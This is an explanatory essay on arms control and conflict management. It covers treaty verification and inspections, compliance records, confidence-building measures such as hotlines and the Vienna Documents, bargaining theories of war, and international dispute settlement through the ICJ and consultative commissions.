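The talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty are a better test because the inspection plan changed during them. The United States first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because in principle it would have let inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The final treaty put permanent monitors at the gate of just one plant in each country. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers devised an X-ray scanner that could tell the two missiles apart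 by their second stages without opening the canister.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly hiding disorganisation. When the Politburo discussed inspections of its forces in Europe in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame". Even after the treaty took effect, the Soviets complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* concludes that such devices help only if the inspected side can confirm how little they record. A more powerful sensor can make a treaty harder to reach if it is also better for spying.

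All these cases warrant some caution, because a government that doesn't want limits can always say it fears spies. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, because it was confident Moscow would refuse and look bad.

### Which technologies are hardest to control?

Almost every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses. Political scientists have argued that two features of a technology determine how much this overlap makes arms control harder. If outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses, inspectors have to look more closely. If armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, inspectors will see more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

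| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with many kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements that rely on spying or restrict inspectors' access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections of civilian plants | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

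Nuclear technology shows that a treaty is possible even when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks, ships or aircraft, and most governments have been willing to admit them.

Arms control in space became harder as satellites gained more uses. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could spot a bomb in orbit. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.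 In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much.

The same reasoning suggests a second explanation for SALT I. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. Missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets at about the same time as satellites improved, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

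### Why deals come when they do

Technology usually changes too slowly to explain why two rivals sign a treaty in one year and not the year before. Vaynman attributes the timing to domestic upheaval, such as a new leader or mass protests, which makes a rival less sure of what a government will do next. This uncertainty can help enemies reach an agreement. Suppose a government gains 3 from a treaty if its rival complies, and loses 1 if the rival cheats but inspectors catch it early. If the government is 90% sure its rival will cheat, it expects to lose 0.6 by signing. If a change of leader in the rival state lowers that to 50%, it expects to gain 1. Without good inspections, it might lose 6 if the rival cheats, so even at 50% it would expect to lose 1.5. Enemies therefore sign only with intrusive monitoring.

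States that already get on fairly well respond differently to upheaval. They may have relied on informal restraint, but now they hedge by putting it into a written agreement, usually with light reporting requirements.

In the dissertation that became the book, Vaynman (2014) tested this on data from 1816 to 2007. Both leadership changes and public unrest made agreements more likely, after allowing for other causes. The INF Treaty fits the pattern. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to judge what Reagan's troubles at home would mean. But Gorbachev also wanted a treaty more than his predecessors had, and it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a leader's actual change in policy.

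### Have states kept their treaties?

Some treaties achieved their goals. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty, with inspectors watching. In 2023 international inspectors confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The interwar naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade, though the signatories kept building other arms.

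A single violation does not always ruin a treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other states to use them, and that North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not start a rush to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, yet the treaty survived until the United States left it in 2002. Egel and Vaynman also cite SALT II, the successor to SALT I, as a treaty that survived violations, but that example is weaker because the Senate never ratified it and Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

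The worst known breach was of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

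Biotechnology is widely used, and its military uses are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. The convention has no inspections. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States rejected routine inspections even after the programme came to light, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a single missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia said that the missile's range was under 500 km and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, as planned, so neither side could send inspectors to settle the matter. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile to long range from a fixed launcher and to shorter range from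 a mobile one, so that neither set of tests alone looked like a violation. The United States left in August 2019, partly because China was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to the United States.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Sceptics think a good record of compliance is little evidence that a treaty works. As Vaynman describes their view, agreements merely reflect what powerful states already want to do. If 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a weapon, and only those 80 sign a ban on it, the ban will have perfect compliance but no effect. The Biological Weapons Convention supports their view. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the treaty did not stop the Soviet programme.

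Egel and Vaynman reply that the history of cheating contradicts the idea that states sign only treaties they intend to keep. This is true, but a treaty hasn't restrained a state that violates it either. Their more convincing argument is that a treaty can be useful even while one side is violating it. American officials used observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty to gather evidence of Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014, and could share it without exposing their intelligence sources.

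The sceptical view also leaves out states that, as in the arming game, will restrain themselves only if they can see the other side doing the same. If the United States and the Soviet Union had each meant to scrap their intermediate-range missiles anyway, they would have had little reason to argue over inspections until the last month of the talks. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. This suggests that the treaty had been holding it back, although it also left partly because it wanted to build such missiles.

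None of this evidence gives a reliable estimate of how much arms control reduces arming overall. States tend to sign treaties they can check, so we can't infer from existing treaties what would happen if states tried to limit the technologies that are hardest to check.

### Treaties under strain in 2025 and 2026

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, have openly withdrawn from it, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Russia never joined, so the ban restrained its neighbours but not Russia, and inspections could not have changed that.

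Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada and the UN say the treaty does not allow this. A state can leave by giving six months' notice. If it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from leaving when mines would be most tempting.

Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The withdrawals can't explain the toll, because the first took effect only in the last week of the year.

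Europe has also lost its limits on conventional forces. A 1990 treaty capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep there. It provided for inspections and led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally left in November 2023. The NATO members then suspended their participation, and nothing has replaced the treaty.

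Nearly all states still belong to the NPT, but they can't agree on how well it is working. Their review conference in New York ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that it deadlocked over Iran, and argues that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, which also caused the ones in 2015 and 2022 to fail. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, blamed Israel and the United States in an interview with Kommersant.

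The disagreements go beyond Iran. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block its final document. Despite the failure, all members are still bound by the treaty, and those without nuclear weapons must still forgo them and accept inspections.

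## How do confidence-building measures lower the risk of war?

Confidence-building measures help prevent wars that neither side wants, which can start when a government misreads a military exercise, an accident or a rival's silence. Even rivals that can't agree to limit their forces can often agree to tell each other what those forces are doing.

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's northern coast. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from a submarine, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would need to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Historians disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

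The second game described earlier, in which war comes from distrust alone, shows how useful a notice is. In that game, a general attacks if the chance that the neighbour is peaceful is below two-thirds. Suppose that of 100 neighbours, 80 are peaceful and 20 plan to attack, and that the general sees troops gathering across the border. All 20 attackers would gather troops, and 24 of the peaceful neighbours would do so for exercises. The chance that this neighbour is peaceful is therefore 24 in 44, or 55%, so the general attacks.

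Now suppose every country has promised to announce its exercises six weeks ahead. Of the 24 peaceful neighbours, 23 give notice and one forgets. Only four of the 20 attackers give notice, because doing so would lose them the advantage of surprise.

| What the general sees | Peaceful neighbours | Attackers | Chance that the neighbour is peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops, where nobody gives notice | 24 | 20 | 55% |
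| Troops, after notice | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| Troops, without the promised notice | 1 | 16 | 6% |

The general can now ignore an announced exercise and has much more reason to worry about an unannounced one. But if 12 of the 20 attackers learn to give notice too, the chance that an announced exercise is genuine drops to 23 in 35, just under two-thirds, and the general attacks again. Notice alone works only while giving it puts attackers at a disadvantage.

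Besides sharing such information, states have adopted three other kinds of measures. Communication measures give governments a quick way to ask about something unexpected. Observation lets foreign officers see an exercise, which makes it harder to pass off an invasion force as a training exercise. Constraints limit what a country's forces may do, but not how large they may be. For instance, a constraint might ban very large exercises held at short notice.

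### From Helsinki to Vienna

Europe has the longest record with such measures. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania promised to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional. The promise covered only a strip of Soviet territory 250 km deep along the country's European borders.

A second conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. According to the history that accompanies the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the delegates spent most of the first 18 months arguing over what the conference was for. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted mainly declarations, while NATO wanted detailed obligations. NATO asked for 45 days' notice of certain military activities, and the delegates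 settled on 42. They stopped the conference clock on their deadline, 19 September 1986, and reached agreement on 22 September.

After the cold war the same group of states, enlarged by the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They tightened the rules in a series of Vienna Documents, most recently in 2011. The Vienna troop thresholds in the table below come from the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

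| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Troops that require notice | More than 25,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 |
| Troops that require observers | None | 17,000 | 13,000 |
| Soviet or Russian territory covered | 250 km from the European borders | Everything west of the Urals | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection on demand | No | Yes | Yes |

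Under the Stockholm agreement, governments had to give notice of parachute drops and amphibious landings involving as few as 3,000 troops. Each government also had to send the others a calendar of the next year's exercises by 15 November. It could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it, or one with more than 75,000 unless it had also given notice a year before that calendar was due.

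All these thresholds are based on the number of soldiers in the field. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. None of the thresholds would have covered Able Archer, because it mainly involved headquarters staff.

### Inspection without a right of refusal

Before Stockholm, a government that suspected its neighbour of hiding a military exercise could only ask about it. The new rules, set out in the OSCE's text of the Stockholm document, let it name an area and demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request, even if it disputed their reasons for coming. They could spend 48 hours inspecting the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep them out of military installations and vehicles,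 but not out of places where large exercises might happen.

If a state may refuse an inspection, its refusal proves little, because even a peaceful government may have secrets to protect or, like the Soviet generals, disorder to hide. Once every state has promised to accept inspections, a refusal breaks the agreement. The 35 states at Stockholm also agreed to send every request and reply to all of them, so each would learn of a refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without having to account for them promptly and admit inspectors. It described the risk of a surprise attack as "remote but still significant".

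No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, so allies could have used up each other's quotas by inspecting one another, leaving none for rivals. The delegates evidently saw this weakness, because they attached a statement promising not to use their alliances to get round the limit.

The Vienna Documents added a way for states to question unusual troop movements. A state that receives a question has 48 hours to answer, and the state that asked can then call a meeting within another 48 hours. The OSCE (2011) listed seven uses of this procedure in its first two decades. Four arose from the wars in Yugoslavia. The other three came in May 2008, when Georgia and Russia questioned each other about drone flights over Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and about alleged violations of a ceasefire there. Both governments answered and attended the meetings, but they were at war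 by August.

Seven uses in 20 years is not many, though governments could also raise their worries at the OSCE's regular meetings in Vienna. The OSCE found no record of governments using two related procedures, one for explaining dangerous military accidents and the other for inviting worried neighbours to visit.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August.

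The line carried typed messages between teletype machines in Washington and Moscow. Its planners rejected a telephone because a leader might say something rash or an interpreter might make a mistake. According to FAS's *Hotline*, a radio circuit served as a backup in case the cable failed. The two governments later added satellite links and fax, and have used email since 2008.

US and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), neither side sent any messages over it in the three weeks before the war, while Egypt expelled UN troops from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Once the fighting started, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days.

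On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline at once, so that the Soviets would not misread the American aircraft heading for the ship, and Kosygin passed the news to Egypt. The hotline's planners had hoped for exchanges like this one.

Two days later Kosygin sent an ultimatum over the same line. If Israel did not stop fighting within hours, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The two men exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The crisis passed that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment.

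The line's speed also caused a problem. While the leaders were exchanging messages, a KGB officer was due to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, it was too late for the answer to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating.

The hotline may be better for correcting facts. American diplomats had complained, to little effect, about Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel. When Johnson made the complaint himself over the hotline, adding "you know where our carriers are", Soviet officials checked with the crews of their own ships in the Mediterranean, who confirmed his account. The charge then disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the enquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow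 had dropped.

Later US administrations did not always use the hotline to calm tensions either. Henry Kissinger recalled sending a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure", and Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Was there really a red telephone hotline during the Cold War* finds no evidence that the line ever averted a nuclear disaster. Such evidence would be hard to find, since nobody can observe how a crisis would have gone without the line.

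Many other rivals have copied the hotline, and some governments have set up separate lines for cyber incidents. India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors of military operations. On 10 May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes, Pakistan's director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop, so the call probably did more to arrange the ceasefire than to persuade either side to accept one.

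A hotline also helps only if governments use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain, and Pakistan complained that India had not called. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Miller notes that North and South Korea use their hotline every day, except when they cut it off in periods of tension.

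### Incidents at sea and risk reduction centres

Leaders can't deal with every incident at sea. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier.

In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep ships that were shadowing each other far enough apart to avoid collisions. They also promised not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other in mock attacks, and to signal their intentions with agreed codes. They set no minimum distance, which would have been hard to agree on and open to dispute. Complaints go through naval attachés, and officers from both navies meet once a year to review them in private.

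In April 1984, when relations were bad, the Soviet carrier Minsk fired flares at the American frigate Harold E. Holt and hit it. The Pentagon protested, but the two navies had a regular meeting where they could argue about it, and the incident did not become a crisis. The agreement helped less in February 1988, when two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed the right to close. Soviet ships warned them by radio and then deliberately bumped them. That dispute was about the law of the sea, and the two governments settled it in 1989 with a joint statement on what the law allowed.

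American officials reported far fewer serious incidents after 1972 than in the late 1960s. No other evidence for these measures comes closer to measuring an effect, but it is still weak. The number of incidents depends partly on what captains choose to report and on how often the ships meet. For example, if 1,000 encounters a year led to 100 incidents before an agreement, and 500 encounters led to 40 afterwards, incidents would have fallen by 60%, but the risk in each encounter would have fallen only from 10% to 8%.

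The agreement's effect is also hard to isolate because US-Soviet relations were already improving when it was signed. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev's governments signed it in 1972, at the same Moscow summit as SALT I. Improved relations could have led to both the agreement and the drop in incidents at sea. The early 1980s are a better test because relations had worsened again. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in those years that incidents were still well below their earlier level. This suggests that the agreement itself helped, though one official's statement can't show how much.

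The same problem affects the evidence from Europe. The State Department's history credits the 1985 summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev with giving the Stockholm talks political momentum. If Europe was safer after 1986, the change in Soviet policy may explain both the increased safety and the Stockholm agreement.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle even more routine messages. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, with staff on duty at all hours. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the defence ministry. They send each other notices in set formats, including warnings of missile launches and, while New START was working, the treaty's thousands of notifications. An office whose job is to pass on such messages should be less likely to lose one, as Moscow did with Norway's launch notice in 1995.

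The centres have occasionally carried less routine messages. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used a cyber channel that runs through them to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. By then, Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails, and much of the material was public.

### When a state wants war

A government that plans a war can use exemptions in the rules to hide its preparations. The Stockholm rules waived the 42 days' notice for exercises called without warning to the troops involved, and required observers at these exercises only if they lasted more than 72 hours. The Vienna Documents kept an exemption for these snap exercises. On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered one for about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea.

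A state can also avoid observation by staying just under a threshold. For their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers. NATO governments thought the true number was several times higher. The threshold applies to troops in a single exercise under a single command, so a government can report a large exercise as several smaller ones. PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, called the Vienna Document one of the few working forms of military cooperation left in Europe, but Russia and Western governments could not agree on how to update it.

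The build-up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine strained the whole system. In early February 2022 NATO expected Russia to have about 30,000 troops in Belarus for a joint exercise. On 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus for details. According to *Vienna Document* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Russia's ambassador to Belarus replied that the forces were below the limit for disclosure. Ukraine asked Russia about the troops near its borders, and Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. Belarus had said that the Russian troops would go home when the exercise ended on 20 February, but that day it announced that they would stay. On 24 February some of them drove south towards Kyiv.

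Defenders of the measures reply that a refusal is itself a warning. The general's example supports them, since the chance that the neighbour is peaceful is only 6% if its troops gather without the promised notice. But that figure assumes that peaceful governments nearly always give notice. For years Russia had held snap exercises and given doubtful troop counts, usually without invading anyone, and each time this made its next failure to give notice a slightly weaker warning.

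A broken promise is easier to use as public evidence than a satellite picture. Ukraine could point to Russia's failure to answer its question without exposing an intelligence source, and people needed no expert training to understand it. By 13 February, however, commercial satellite images had been showing the build-up for months and the US government was openly predicting an invasion. Several European governments still doubted that an invasion was coming, and Russia's silence does not seem to have changed their minds.

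## How do states settle disputes, including disputes over a treaty?

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful deal should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops governments from finding such a deal. Suppose A and B both claim land worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do each side damage worth 10. A can expect 50 from fighting, and B 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

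One obstacle is that each government knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and has reason to lie about it. Say B thinks A is equally likely to be weak, with a 60% chance of winning a war, or strong, with an 85% chance. A strong A can expect 75 from war, so B must offer 75 to be sure of peace, which leaves B with 25. If B offers 50 instead, a weak A accepts and B keeps 50, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 5. B can expect 27.5 on average from the lower offer, which is more than 25, so it makes that offer and accepts a 50% chance of war. A strong A could announce its strength, but B couldn't rely on the announcement, because a weak A would say the same thing to get 75 instead of 50.

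Governments also can't trust a rival to keep a deal once the balance of power has shifted. Suppose the land that A and B dispute yields 100 a decade for two decades, a war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the land. A has a 70% chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance in ten years. By attacking now, A can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. B would rather promise A 70 a decade, which would leave B with 60 in all, than fight now and expect 50. But in the second decade B could expect 80 from fighting, so it would let A have at most 20. Even if A took everything in the first decade, it would get at most 120 in total, so it attacks.

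Powell (2006) found that a large, rapid shift in power can make bargaining break down in three kinds of conflict: attacks on rising powers, wars in which striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over places that strengthen whoever holds them, such as the Golan Heights.

Even when power is stable, a settlement may require both sides to keep arming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023), in *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, show that a state may fight now to avoid that spending later. For example, two equal states split 100 a decade evenly and each spends 15 on arms, so peace leaves each with 35 a decade. War would destroy a fifth of the remaining 70 and give each side an even chance of winning the rest, which is worth 28. In the next decade, the winner would have all 100 and no need to arm, and an even chance of that is worth 50. Over two decades, war is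 therefore worth 78 to each side and peace is worth 70.

In this example, a state does better by going to war if its discount factor d is above 7/15, or about 0.47. Patience therefore makes war more attractive here, whereas it made restraint more attractive in the arming game. The results differ because war in this model removes the rival for good, which few modern wars do. Trade can reverse the result, because war would end the trade.

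The last obstacle is a stake that the parties can't divide, such as which prince should rule Spain. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since the side that gives way could accept payment or a concession on another issue. When leaders refuse any compromise, the reason is usually domestic politics.

### The methods in the UN Charter

Article 33 of the UN Charter requires states whose dispute might endanger peace to seek a peaceful solution first. It lists six main methods and mentions regional organisations.

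| Method | Who decides | Does the result bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | Only if they sign an agreement | China and Russia settled the last of their border in 2004 |
| Inquiry | A commission, on the facts | Not unless the parties agree that it will | Britain and Russia, after the Dogger Bank shooting of 1904 |
| Mediation | The parties, helped by an outsider's proposals | Only if they sign an agreement | Argentina and Chile, over the Beagle Channel, 1979–84 |
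| Conciliation | The parties, after a commission recommends terms | Only if they sign an agreement | Australia and Timor-Leste, over their sea boundary, 2016–18 |
| Arbitration | Arbitrators, usually chosen by the parties | Yes | Britain paid the United States $15.5 million in 1872–73 for damage by Confederate warships built in Britain |
| Judicial settlement | A standing court | Yes | Libya gave up the Aouzou Strip to Chad in 1994 |

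An inquiry suits a dispute about facts. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan mistook British trawlers in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them. Many people in Britain wanted war, but the two governments asked admirals from five countries to investigate. The admirals found that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation.

A non-binding method can succeed where a binding one has failed. In 1977 arbitrators awarded Chile three islands near the Beagle Channel, at the tip of South America. Argentina declared the award void and came close to invading in December 1978. Pope John Paul II then offered to mediate. Under a treaty signed in 1984, Chile kept the islands and Argentina got most of the disputed rights at sea. The mediator could propose this kind of trade, whereas the arbitrators had ruled on ownership. But Argentina's military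 government had also fallen by then, and the elected government that replaced it was keener to settle.

Timor-Leste had to use conciliation because Australia had withdrawn from binding settlement of sea boundaries in 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea still obliged Australia to go before a conciliation commission, though not to accept its advice. The two countries signed a boundary treaty in March 2018.

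Measuring what mediators achieve is difficult because they don't work on a random sample of disputes. If they take on the hardest ones, they may help a lot even if their success rate is low. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley studied international crises since the First World War and found that mediation helps in the short run, but the parties are more likely to fight again later, especially if the mediator used threats or rewards to get a deal. This fits the commitment problem, since a powerful mediator can make a bad bargain worth signing, but the parties have less reason to keep it once the mediator loses interest.

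Mediators can also help with private information, but only if the parties believe them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a mediator who cares only about peace is hard to believe. In a dispute between states A and B, such a mediator would tell B that A is ready to fight whether or not it was true, because fear would lead B to make concessions. B has more reason to believe a mediator who favors B and still advises it to concede.

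### The World Court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's main court, can hear a case between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. A handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists three ways to accept it. Two states can sign a special agreement to submit a dispute, as Libya and Chad did. They can join a treaty that sends disputes about the treaty to the court. Or each can declare in advance that it accepts the court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration.

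In July 2025, the United Nations listed 74 states with declarations accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If a dispute arose between two of the UN's 193 members chosen at random, the chance that both had made a declaration would be only about 15%, and many declarations exclude certain kinds of dispute. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force. Llamzon notes in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2008) that scholars have long blamed the court's weakness on its reliance on states' consent.

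States use the International Court of Justice more than they once did. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) report in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that the court typically handled one or two cases a year in the 1970s and now handles 20 to 30. In May 2025, the court reported that 22 of its 25 pending cases were disputes between states and the other three were requests for advisory opinions (International Court of Justice, 2025).

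Governments usually obey the final judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, examined 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor. Both sides carried out 25 of them without further litigation and three more after going back to court. The exception was a 1997 ruling on a Danube dam project, which found both Hungary and Slovakia at fault. Both sides eventually complied in all nine cases between two non-democracies, so democracies do not account for the good record.

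This record makes the court look somewhat more effective than it is. The list leaves out cases the court could not hear, such as Greece's claim against Turkey over the Aegean seabed. It counts Iceland as having complied with a 1974 ruling on fishing, although Iceland refused to take part in the case and its patrol boats were clashing with British ships again by late 1975. Compliance doesn't always end a dispute. Thailand withdrew from the temple of Preah Vihear after the court ruled for Cambodia in 1962, but the two countries fought near it between 2008 and 2011 and along their border again in 2025.

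Consent also makes it hard to tell how much the court changes what governments do, because those that agree to a hearing may already be willing to lose. *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (2002) found that governments tend to agree to arbitrate over territory when domestic politics prevents them from negotiating concessions. A leader who would be forced out for giving up land in a negotiation may be able to stay in office if a ruling requires it. In *International institutions and compliance with agreements*, Mitchell and Hensel found that compliance is more likely when international institutions help to settle a dispute than when other outsiders do, particularly if the institution's decision is binding.

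The court has had much less success with ongoing wars. It ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah. These were provisional measures, binding orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. Garay and colleagues find that the governments largely ignored them.

A state that wins a judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but the Council has never done so. Garay and colleagues propose that obeying the court is a duty owed to all states, so any state could respond to defiance with countermeasures, such as suspending obligations it owes to the offender. This would bypass the Council but would not guarantee compliance. Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine after dozens of governments imposed sanctions on it in 2022.

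### Disputes over whether a party is cheating

Few arms control treaties send disputes to a court. A government accused of cheating rarely wants outside judges to examine its weapons, and its accuser may not want to reveal how it got its evidence. Rivals often discuss compliance in private instead, through a standing body of the treaty's parties called a consultative commission. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

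Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The commissioners took turns presiding. They had no neutral chairman and no vote, so they could settle a question only by agreeing. Their rules kept the proceedings private unless both consented to publication.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of what the commission did with several complaints:

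- In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union digging new silos, which would have broken SALT I if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were for launch crews. American intelligence came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in 1977.
- In 1973 and 1974 an air-defence radar appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles, perhaps as a step towards a banned defence. The Soviets denied testing it for that purpose, but the activity stopped soon after the United States complained.
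- In 1976 the Soviets admitted, before the Americans had raised it, that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed to finish by 1 June and to keep submarines with replacement launchers from starting sea trials until then.
- The Soviets complained about shelters over American missile silos. The United States said they kept out bad weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

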